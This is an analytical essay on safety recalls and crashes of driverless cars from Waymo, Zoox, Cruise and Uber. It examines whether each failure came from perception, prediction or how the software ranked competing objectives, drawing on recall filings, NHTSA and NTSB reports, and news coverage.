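The vehicle count for the school bus recall comes from Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The two freeway entries draw on Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction*, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

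### Wrong predictions and repeated crashes

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop. Several minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still straddling the lanes. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

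Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crashes to prediction. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it stayed at an angle instead of following in the tow truck's path, and the software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Waymo doesn't say what the software predicted, but it may have been that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, as towed vehicles normally do, and clear the lane.

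Nothing in this account suggests that the software undervalued avoiding a crash. A planner working from a false forecast can steer into a vehicle even if its cost function penalizes collisions very heavily, so raising the penalty would not have helped. Waymo describes the remedy only as a software update to mitigate the issue, but the update presumably changed how the cars predict the movement of vehicles towed in this way.

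Both cars hit the same truck because they ran the same software. If one human driver in a hundred would misjudge such a truck, the chance that two drivers would both hit it is one in 10,000, assuming their errors are independent. But if two cars share a flaw that the scene triggers and the first crashes, the second probably will too. Human errors aren't fully independent, since an odd sight can fool many people. Still, drivers differ from one another, while Waymo reported on the recall form that 100% of its cars had the defect.

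The first crash did nothing to prevent the second. Waymo began installing the update nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024, and each car had the same flaw until it received the update. However, a single update can repair a whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers.

A badly chosen penalty or ranking can repeat across a fleet just as a flaw in prediction can, because every car has a copy. A large fleet will also encounter rare situations that a small one never does. If one car would encounter a certain situation once in a thousand years, a fleet of 4,000 will encounter it about four times a year.

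Zoox reported a similar failure after an empty robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the problem arose above 40 mph, when another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane, and plan its path accordingly. By the time the prediction proved wrong, the robotaxi might be unable to avoid a collision. Zoox first kept its driverless cars off roads faster than 40 mph, then updated the software within nine days of the crash.

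A less confident planner, one that gave more weight to the chance of the other car stopping, might have slowed down early enough. How much a car should slow for something it considers unlikely depends partly on how bad a crash would be compared with braking needlessly, so even in this case the line between prediction and specification is not completely clear.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, recalled its software in spring 2023 after one of its cars mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus and ran into the back of it. Cruise issued a better-known recall later that year, after a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

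### Hazards that counted for too little

The pole and flood recalls look different, because in both the software had registered the hazard. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
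- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but judging by its name, it seems to estimate how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs something like this, or it would brake as hard for a drifting carrier bag as for a concrete block. If a low score meant a small penalty for hitting the pole, the planner could choose a path through the pole to reach a convenient place to stop. That error would be in how the software valued an outcome, unlike the towed truck case, where the forecast was wrong.

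However, the score came from the perception system, and Waymo's description is consistent with two different faults. The system may have mistaken the pole for something soft, such as a bush, in which case the planner responded reasonably to bad information. Or it may have recognised the pole but the software rated poles as harmless, in which case the fault was in the specification.

A hard road edge on the map would have provided a second safeguard, acting more like a fixed rule than a penalty. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard edges to the map to meet its own specifications near such objects, which implies that the map had previously fallen short of them. The fourth condition also shows how a flaw like this can stay hidden. If a dustbin had stood beside the pole, the car might have avoided both, and a test in that alley would have succeeded without exposing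 the flaw.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It describes the defect generally as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

This nearly fits the definition of a specification failure, because the car had the relevant information and took the wrong action. It is also a more serious version of the puddle problem that Elluswamy uses to argue against hand-written cost functions. Slowing down is a good response to shallow water, but a slow car can still lose control in deep water, so a penalty that suits puddles will be much too low for floods.

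Waymo doesn't explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. Stopping there is risky because another driver might rear-end the car, and the software may have given that risk more weight than the danger of the water. Or it may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to measure when the surface hides the road. But the car had still detected that the water might be impassable. Its designers determine, directly or through training, how high the estimated probability of danger must be before the car stops, so the failure was probably at least partly one of specification.

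The interim remedy didn't change this choice. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by imposing weather restrictions and altering its maps to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. If a burst water main flooded a fast road on a dry day, a car with only this remedy might still slow down and drive in. NHTSA wrote on 11 May, in its letter acknowledging the recall (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and it required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

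The collisions with chains and gates are harder to interpret. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. After opening an investigation, NHTSA listed seven that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then told the agency about the other nine. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded to the detection.

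That "or" covers two kinds of failure. Some cars may not have detected a chain properly because it is thin. Others may have detected a barrier but treated it as something they could drive through, as the car in the alley apparently did with the pole. Waymo doesn't sort the 16 collisions into these groups or describe what the new software changed. It reports only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting such barriers.

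### Stops that ended too soon

In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet because of how its cars respond to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the recall followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but the officer "was then temporarily obstructed". *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面), cited NHTSA's recall information that cars that had stopped in response to an officer's signal might not remain stopped, and could enter the junction without permission.

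The car must therefore have recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. The failure seems to have come afterwards. A human driver knows that an instruction to stop lasts until the officer gives another one, even if a lorry passes between them. If Waymo's software applied the instruction only while it could detect the officer, its designers had left unspecified how long an instruction lasts. If the software was designed to keep track of an officer it couldn't see but failed to do so, the failure was at least partly one of perception. The published accounts don't establish which of these happened or explain what the update changed. Claims Journal reported that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, about two weeks before the recall became public.

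Zoox had a similar problem with a person on the ground. On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into an empty, stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a car standing still or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could stop detecting a person lying in certain positions right next to it.

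Zoox attributes this to a detection failure, and the description supports that. But a careful driver who had seen someone fall beside the car would not pull away just because the person was now out of view. A rule that kept the car still until it had accounted for everyone last seen nearby could have made up for the detection failure. In Waymo's case, a rule about waiting for an officer's release might have done the same.

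Waymo's school bus recall also involved cars that stopped correctly and set off too early, but there the company identified a badly ranked objective as the cause. All three cases would look much the same to a bystander.

### Competing objectives in Zoox's lane crossings

Of Zoox's recalls, the one filed in December 2025 is the most likely example of a conflict between objectives. On 26 August one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data and by 5 December had found 62 cases of a car unnecessarily crossing a lane line at or near a junction, none of which led to a collision.

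Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists three causes: errors in labelling double-parked vehicles, sudden changes of route, and "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". The labelling errors suggest a perception failure. If a car mistakes a queue at a traffic light for a row of double-parked vehicles, it may cross the line to get past them, which would be reasonable if they were double-parked.

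The routing changes are more ambiguous. A driver who learns too late that they should have turned right usually carries on and finds another way. A car that crosses a lane line to make the turn may be giving too much weight to its route, or the route may have changed halfway through a manoeuvre and left it no good path. Zoox's short description doesn't distinguish between the two.

People want cars to keep junctions clear and to stay out of the oncoming lane. When traffic ahead stops suddenly, a car already in the junction may be able to do only one of these. Clearing the junction by stopping in front of oncoming traffic would be the more dangerous choice. This resembles the nuTonomy example of a car that must either squeeze past an obstacle or cross a line, except that here oncoming drivers may not expect the car to be in their lane.

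But Zoox calls these attempts "poorly executed", which suggests that the cars had a sensible aim and carried it out badly. Perhaps they had enough room to clear the junction without crossing the line, and the planner chose a clumsy path. The filing shows that two objectives were involved, but not that the software ranked them wrongly. Zoox also doesn't say how many of the 62 crossings each cause accounts for, so the conflict between the objectives could explain most of them or very few. A software update on 7 November addressed some of the crossings, and another on 19 December addressed further causes.

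Less is known about Zoox's recall of March 2025. *Zoox, Inc. Recalls Reported in 2025* lists 258 vehicles that could brake hard unexpectedly, and The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) adds that two incidents prompted the recall. A car can brake like this because it detects something that isn't there or gives a small risk too much weight.

### What recall notices cannot show

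All of these accounts depend on what the companies chose to disclose. Waymo left the "cause" field empty in its filings on the school bus, the truck, the pole, the gates and the flood. Zoox usually filled it in, but not for its July 2026 recall. Neither company published the objective functions, training signals or logs that would let an outsider check its explanation.

NHTSA's summaries are sometimes blunter than the companies' filings. Waymo wrote that its cars might "slow but not stop" for a flooded lane, while NHTSA wrote that they might "slow and then drive into standing water". Zoox described unnecessary lane crossings. In the summary reproduced in *Ads software error may cause vehicle to cross center line*, NHTSA wrote that cars may "drive into or stop in front of oncoming traffic". NHTSA's wording makes the danger clearer but adds no independent evidence about its cause.

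The number of recalls also depends on when a company decides that a problem is a safety defect. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with remote guidance from a Zoox employee. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes this as the only such event the company had experienced, and Zoox filed the recall within four weeks. Waymo filed its recall over chains and gates more than two years after the earliest of the 16 collisions, and more than four months after the new software had reached every car. If Waymo had filed as readily as Zoox, the same collisions might have led to a much earlier recall, or to several recalls.

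NHTSA can influence that decision. Waymo discussed the towed truck with the agency five times before deciding to file, and still described the circumstances as exceptionally rare and the collisions as minor. In a letter about driverless cars, NHTSA later described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the agency was demanding a solution from manufacturers. Such pressure may lead companies to file recalls they would not have filed a year earlier, even if their cars are driving no worse.

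The table lists two Waymo recalls in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026. Over that period the number of vehicles in Waymo's filings rose tenfold, from 444 to 4,488, so recalls grew much more slowly than the fleet. Three of the four recalls in 2026 concerned freeways or other fast roads, which may partly reflect where the cars were driving. A proper comparison would need the miles driven on each kind of road, which the recall form has no field for.

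The vehicle counts can mislead too. A count of 4,488 means that 4,488 vehicles had the software, whether or not they misbehaved. Zoox's count fell from 332 in December 2025 to 105 in July 2026, at least partly because the earlier recall included test vehicles with human drivers and the later one covered only driverless robotaxis.

Finally, companies file these notices about safety defects, so many other things people want from a driver will never appear in them. A manufacturer would rarely have to recall a car for soaking a pedestrian or holding up traffic while waiting for a passenger.

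## School buses and closed freeway lanes: failures that returned after a software fix

A company usually files a recall notice at about the time it repairs the defect, so the notice can't show how well the repair worked. Later records show that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update in November 2025, and kept entering closed freeway lanes after another in June 2026. When a failure returns after a repair, either the repair was too narrow or something else was also going wrong.

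### How a new prediction method exposed a wrong ranking

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and its crossing arm extended (a bar at the front that keeps children where the driver can see them). According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 in October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that other such incidents had occurred.

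Waymo explained in its recall notice to NHTSA that it had long designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This is usually what people want, since a car that blocks a bus from pulling out ought to move. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo said that with the new method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

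Waymo doesn't explain why the new method had this effect. The method may have predicted that the bus was about to pull away, in which case a car waiting in front would seem to be in the bus's path. Waymo also doesn't state in the notice that the new predictor was learned, so the case is not evidence that learned components are especially prone to such failures.

A change in a car's predictions can reverse its choice even when the penalties stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the penalty for passing a stopped school bus is 5 points, and the penalty for staying put is 8 points multiplied by the estimated chance that the car is impeding a priority vehicle. If the old predictor puts that chance at 0.2, the penalty for staying is 1.6 points and the car stays. If the new predictor puts it at 0.7, the penalty for staying is 5.6 points and the car passes the bus. The choice changes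 when the estimate exceeds 0.625. Engineers who tested these penalties with the old predictor might never have seen an estimate that high.

The last column of the table shows what the car would do if waiting for the bus took priority over not impeding anyone.

| Estimated chance of impeding | Does the software register the bus's signals? | Cost of staying | Cost of passing | Choice with weighted costs | Choice with a priority order |
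|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 1.6 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 0.7 | Yes | 5.6 | 5 | Go | Stay |
| 0.7 | No | 5.6 | 0 | Go | Go |

Engineers could also prevent the flip by raising the penalty for passing above 8 points, the maximum penalty for staying. But if they later added a penalty for delaying the traffic behind, the total penalty for staying could exceed the new figure too. A priority order doesn't have this problem. Neither repair helps in the bottom row, where the software has misinterpreted the signals and detects no reason to wait.

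Waymo says its updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over "appropriately remaining stationary" for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. That description resembles a priority order, but Waymo doesn't disclose whether its engineers changed a ranking, raised a penalty or retrained a network.

Waymo probably ranked the two objectives just as wrongly before August, but they rarely conflicted at a school bus until the new predictor came into use.

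### Citations and incident counts in Austin

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October 2025 while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars were passing school buses. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The release also contained other improvements to how the cars behave around stopped school buses. In the recall notice, Waymo reported 12 citations related to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

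The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents in a letter that asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about that letter on 24 November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo counted 12 citations across all its cities, so at least seven of the Austin incidents must have either led to no citation that Waymo knew of or had a cause that Waymo considered unrelated to the defect.

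The district also told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo installed the update gradually, so some of these cars may still have been running the old version. Waymo refused to suspend service at school times and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

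Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that by early January the district knew of 20 incidents in the school year, only one more than in the November letter. The weeks between included two school holidays, but the slow rise suggests that the update had fixed at least part of the problem.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked how often each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let investigators calculate a rate of incidents as well as a count. For each incident, they requested video, the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and an explanation of the decision. They also asked what part remote workers played, and what criteria allowed a car or a remote worker to decide to pass a stopped bus. With full answers, NHTSA could separate incidents in which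 the software had determined that the car was in the way from those in which it had misinterpreted the bus.

### A remote worker's wrong answer

The best-documented incident after the update happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. A school bus had stopped to pick up children on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

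Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car, still waiting, sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus without a crash, and people were presumably driving all of them except the Waymo car.

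The car stopped, and it moved again only after it received a wrong answer. Nothing in this account suggests that it moved to get out of anyone's way. The incident is closest to a perception failure, except that a person made the mistake. It belongs in the bottom row of the table, where even a perfect ranking does not keep the car in place.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake. It combined two questions, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB does not report what the worker could see, or what likelihood the car's software assigned to the signals being active.

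The way the car used the answer may also have been a specification failure. Waiting needlessly for a parked bus causes a short delay, while passing an active one puts children at risk, so a cautious designer might require more than a single "No" before letting the car go. If the sensors had clearly registered flashing lights and the software still let one answer override them, it gave the remote worker too much authority. If a poor view left the car with little evidence either way, relying on the worker was more reasonable.

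The five other vehicles complicate Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, the company's Safety Board had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Waymo's cars may well do better than the drivers on that street, but Texas law requires every driver to stop and remain stopped.

The NTSB also lists an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. When it published its account in March, it had not yet determined the probable cause of the 12 January incident or the similar ones in Austin.

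### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The public version of the filing omits the total. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

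Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents may have happened in the four months after the update, before some further change to the software or remote assistance stopped them.

But citations miss some failures. Waymo found the earliest known case of the defect through its own monitoring. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on, and it received no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

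NHTSA's "majority" is also easy to misread, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update was nearly a year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to about 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the real rate may have fallen further or not at all. The number of encounters with school buses, which NHTSA requested in December 2025, would allow a proper comparison.

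### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

The freeway failures began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. In recall 26E-035, Waymo reports that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which points to a perception failure. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

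On 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. They drove between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one beside it, and this time there was no ramp sign they could have missed. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again. All 13 entries happened on three dates, so they may represent only a few situations, in each of which several cars with the same software made the same error.

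Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a specification failure and the second a perception failure, but Waymo doesn't say which applies to each car.

The company doesn't name the other hazards, but merging traffic may have been one. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, as saying that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Where a lane is closed, traffic squeezes into the remaining ones, and the closed lane is empty. A planner that gives heavy weight to avoiding other vehicles could rate the empty lane as the safest place on the road, even if it also penalised crossing a line of cones. A human driver would normally take the cones and the missing traffic as signs that something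 was wrong.

When Waymo first filed the recall on 17 June, it described the remedy only in general terms. In the amended notice of 2 July, Waymo said the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more suitable priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo said the software also improves how a car in a construction zone responds to emergency vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a ride in May in which police chased a Waymo car through a construction zone.

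Avoiding construction zones should not take priority over avoiding every other hazard, and Waymo did not claim that it now does. If a lorry is about to hit the car from the side, an empty coned-off lane may be the best place to go. Strict priority would suit stopping for school buses better, since a car already stopped for a bus will rarely need to drive past it to avoid something worse.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the driverless fleet by 29 June.

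### New entries in October and November

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. On 6 November it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice that Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes marked as closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles described an incident in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. This was almost certainly the incident in the recall documents, although the sources disagree about the date. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, which would be before the latest update. Rivers, drawing on the recall documents, gives 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November,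 says the incident happened "last week", which fits the later date.

According to Rivers, a day after the three entries, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all traffic behind them. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that another driver filmed the attempt.

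The published accounts don't explain why the car did this. It may not have recognised the vehicles ahead as police, or it may have recognised them but treated them as slow traffic to overtake, because nothing in its rules or training covered a rolling roadblock. The second explanation would be a clear case of an unspecified objective. The car could have measured the patrol cars' position and speed correctly and still failed to understand why they were driving slowly.

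On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the cars' repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, and noted that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was the company's second there in 2026, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

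Waymo filed recall 26E-086 on 19 November, covering its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The company attributed the entries into closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal. At the end of November it still had no final remedy and was only keeping the cars off freeways.

| Repair | What Waymo changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
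| After the Phoenix entries of April 2026 | Temporary freeway restrictions, then operational measures for closures | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May |
| 16 to 29 June 2026 | Better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them, and lower speeds | Eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November 2026 | An update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November |
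| November 2026 | No freeway driving | No final remedy by the end of the month |

### Why the failures may have returned

One explanation is that Waymo repaired individual cases of a more general problem. People want a car to stay out of a closed road however the closure is marked, whether by a sign, a row of cones or a patrol car weaving across the lanes. If engineers respond to each incident by improving how the car handles that kind of marking, the next unfamiliar marking can lead to the same failure. The order of events on the freeways fits this explanation quite well, since the April repair came after cars had driven past ramp signs, and the next cars to enter drove between cones.

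But the June update was broader than a patch for one case, because it addressed recognition, priority and speed together. Three cars still drove into coned-off lanes in November, much as seven had in May. The repair was therefore inadequate, but the ranking of hazards was not necessarily still at fault. The software may have remained poor at recognising some arrangements of cones.

The other explanation is that the later incidents had different causes from the ones Waymo had fixed. The Austin incident of 12 January is good evidence for this. The car stopped for the bus and waited for an answer, so the incident could have happened even if Waymo had completely repaired the ranking. Waymo's engineers had found the ranking flaw while investigating a rise in such incidents, which suggests that cars had occasionally passed school buses for other reasons even before the August release.

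The evidence that the cause changed is weaker for the freeway failures. In June Waymo listed wrong priorities as a possible cause. In the November notice, as Wilkins quotes it, the defect was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The new wording puts recognition first and doesn't mention other hazards, perhaps because the June update had corrected the priorities. However, "failing to avoid" could still cover a car that recognised a closed lane and entered it anyway.

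The school bus record supports the second explanation better than the first, at least for the one later incident with a detailed account. The freeway record shows that the repair was inadequate, but not whether the problem was in perception or in specification. Settling the question for the buses would require knowing whether the cars that drove on after November 2025 had again calculated that they were in the way, and for the freeways, whether the cars had registered the lanes as closed before entering them. Waymo's logs may contain both answers, and NHTSA's recall query should produce at least the answer about the buses.

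## Three pedestrian crashes and the investigations that followed

An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged another woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Investigators of these earlier crashes obtained the kind of logs that would settle the questions about Waymo's school bus and freeway incidents, and published much of what they found. Less is on record about a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, and the dispute there is mostly about what the car did before the child came into view.

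### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber was using the SUV to test its automated driving system, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The speed limit was 45 mph, and there was no crosswalk. The table uses the reconstruction in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

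| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
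| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. This perception failure led to a prediction failure because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. A few seconds of stored positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, even without a correct label.

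Classifying Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough for the software to predict her path, because it assigned likely goals to pedestrians near crosswalks but not to pedestrians elsewhere. It could predict that someone would cross mid-block only by extending their recent movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Signs prohibited crossing where Herzberg did, although decorative bricks on the central reservation looked like a path. She was crossing illegally, but people still want drivers to avoid hitting pedestrians who do so.

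By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected a bicycle in the car's path and predicted an imminent collision. The failure that followed was in Uber's specification, which defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it didn't alert the operator during that time. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

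When the danger remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Its rules for hard braking therefore did not distinguish between hitting someone at 15 mph and at 39 mph, the speed at which the car hit Herzberg.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so a car braking as hard as it could from that point would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Removing the delay alone would not have slowed the car that much, because under Uber's limits braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time left before impact.

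Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the Volvo's brake module had no way to rank conflicting commands from them. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

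All of this left emergency braking to the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She began looking down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Uber recorded video of its operators but rarely reviewed it. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

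Uber's reliance on a human operator made the delay in braking look more reasonable than it was. An operator can make up for software that won't brake in an emergency only if someone makes sure the operator is watching. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

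### The Cruise car before the impact

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. Moments later, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the robotaxi and drove away.

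Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to do a technical analysis of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both. Philip Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry. The last column of the table below is an interpretation of these events.

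| Seconds from impact | Event | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 to −5.3 | The software predicts that the woman will clear the robotaxi's lane, and the car speeds up to 13.5 mph while she crosses it | Possibly specification |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one | Prediction |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, and the robotaxi continues at 17.6 mph | Prediction or specification |
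| −2.0 | The software loses continuous track of her | Perception |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead, when immediate braking would still avoid her | Perception |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | Late response |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact | Perception |
| 1.83 | A twentieth of a second after stopping, it begins to pull over | Perception and specification |
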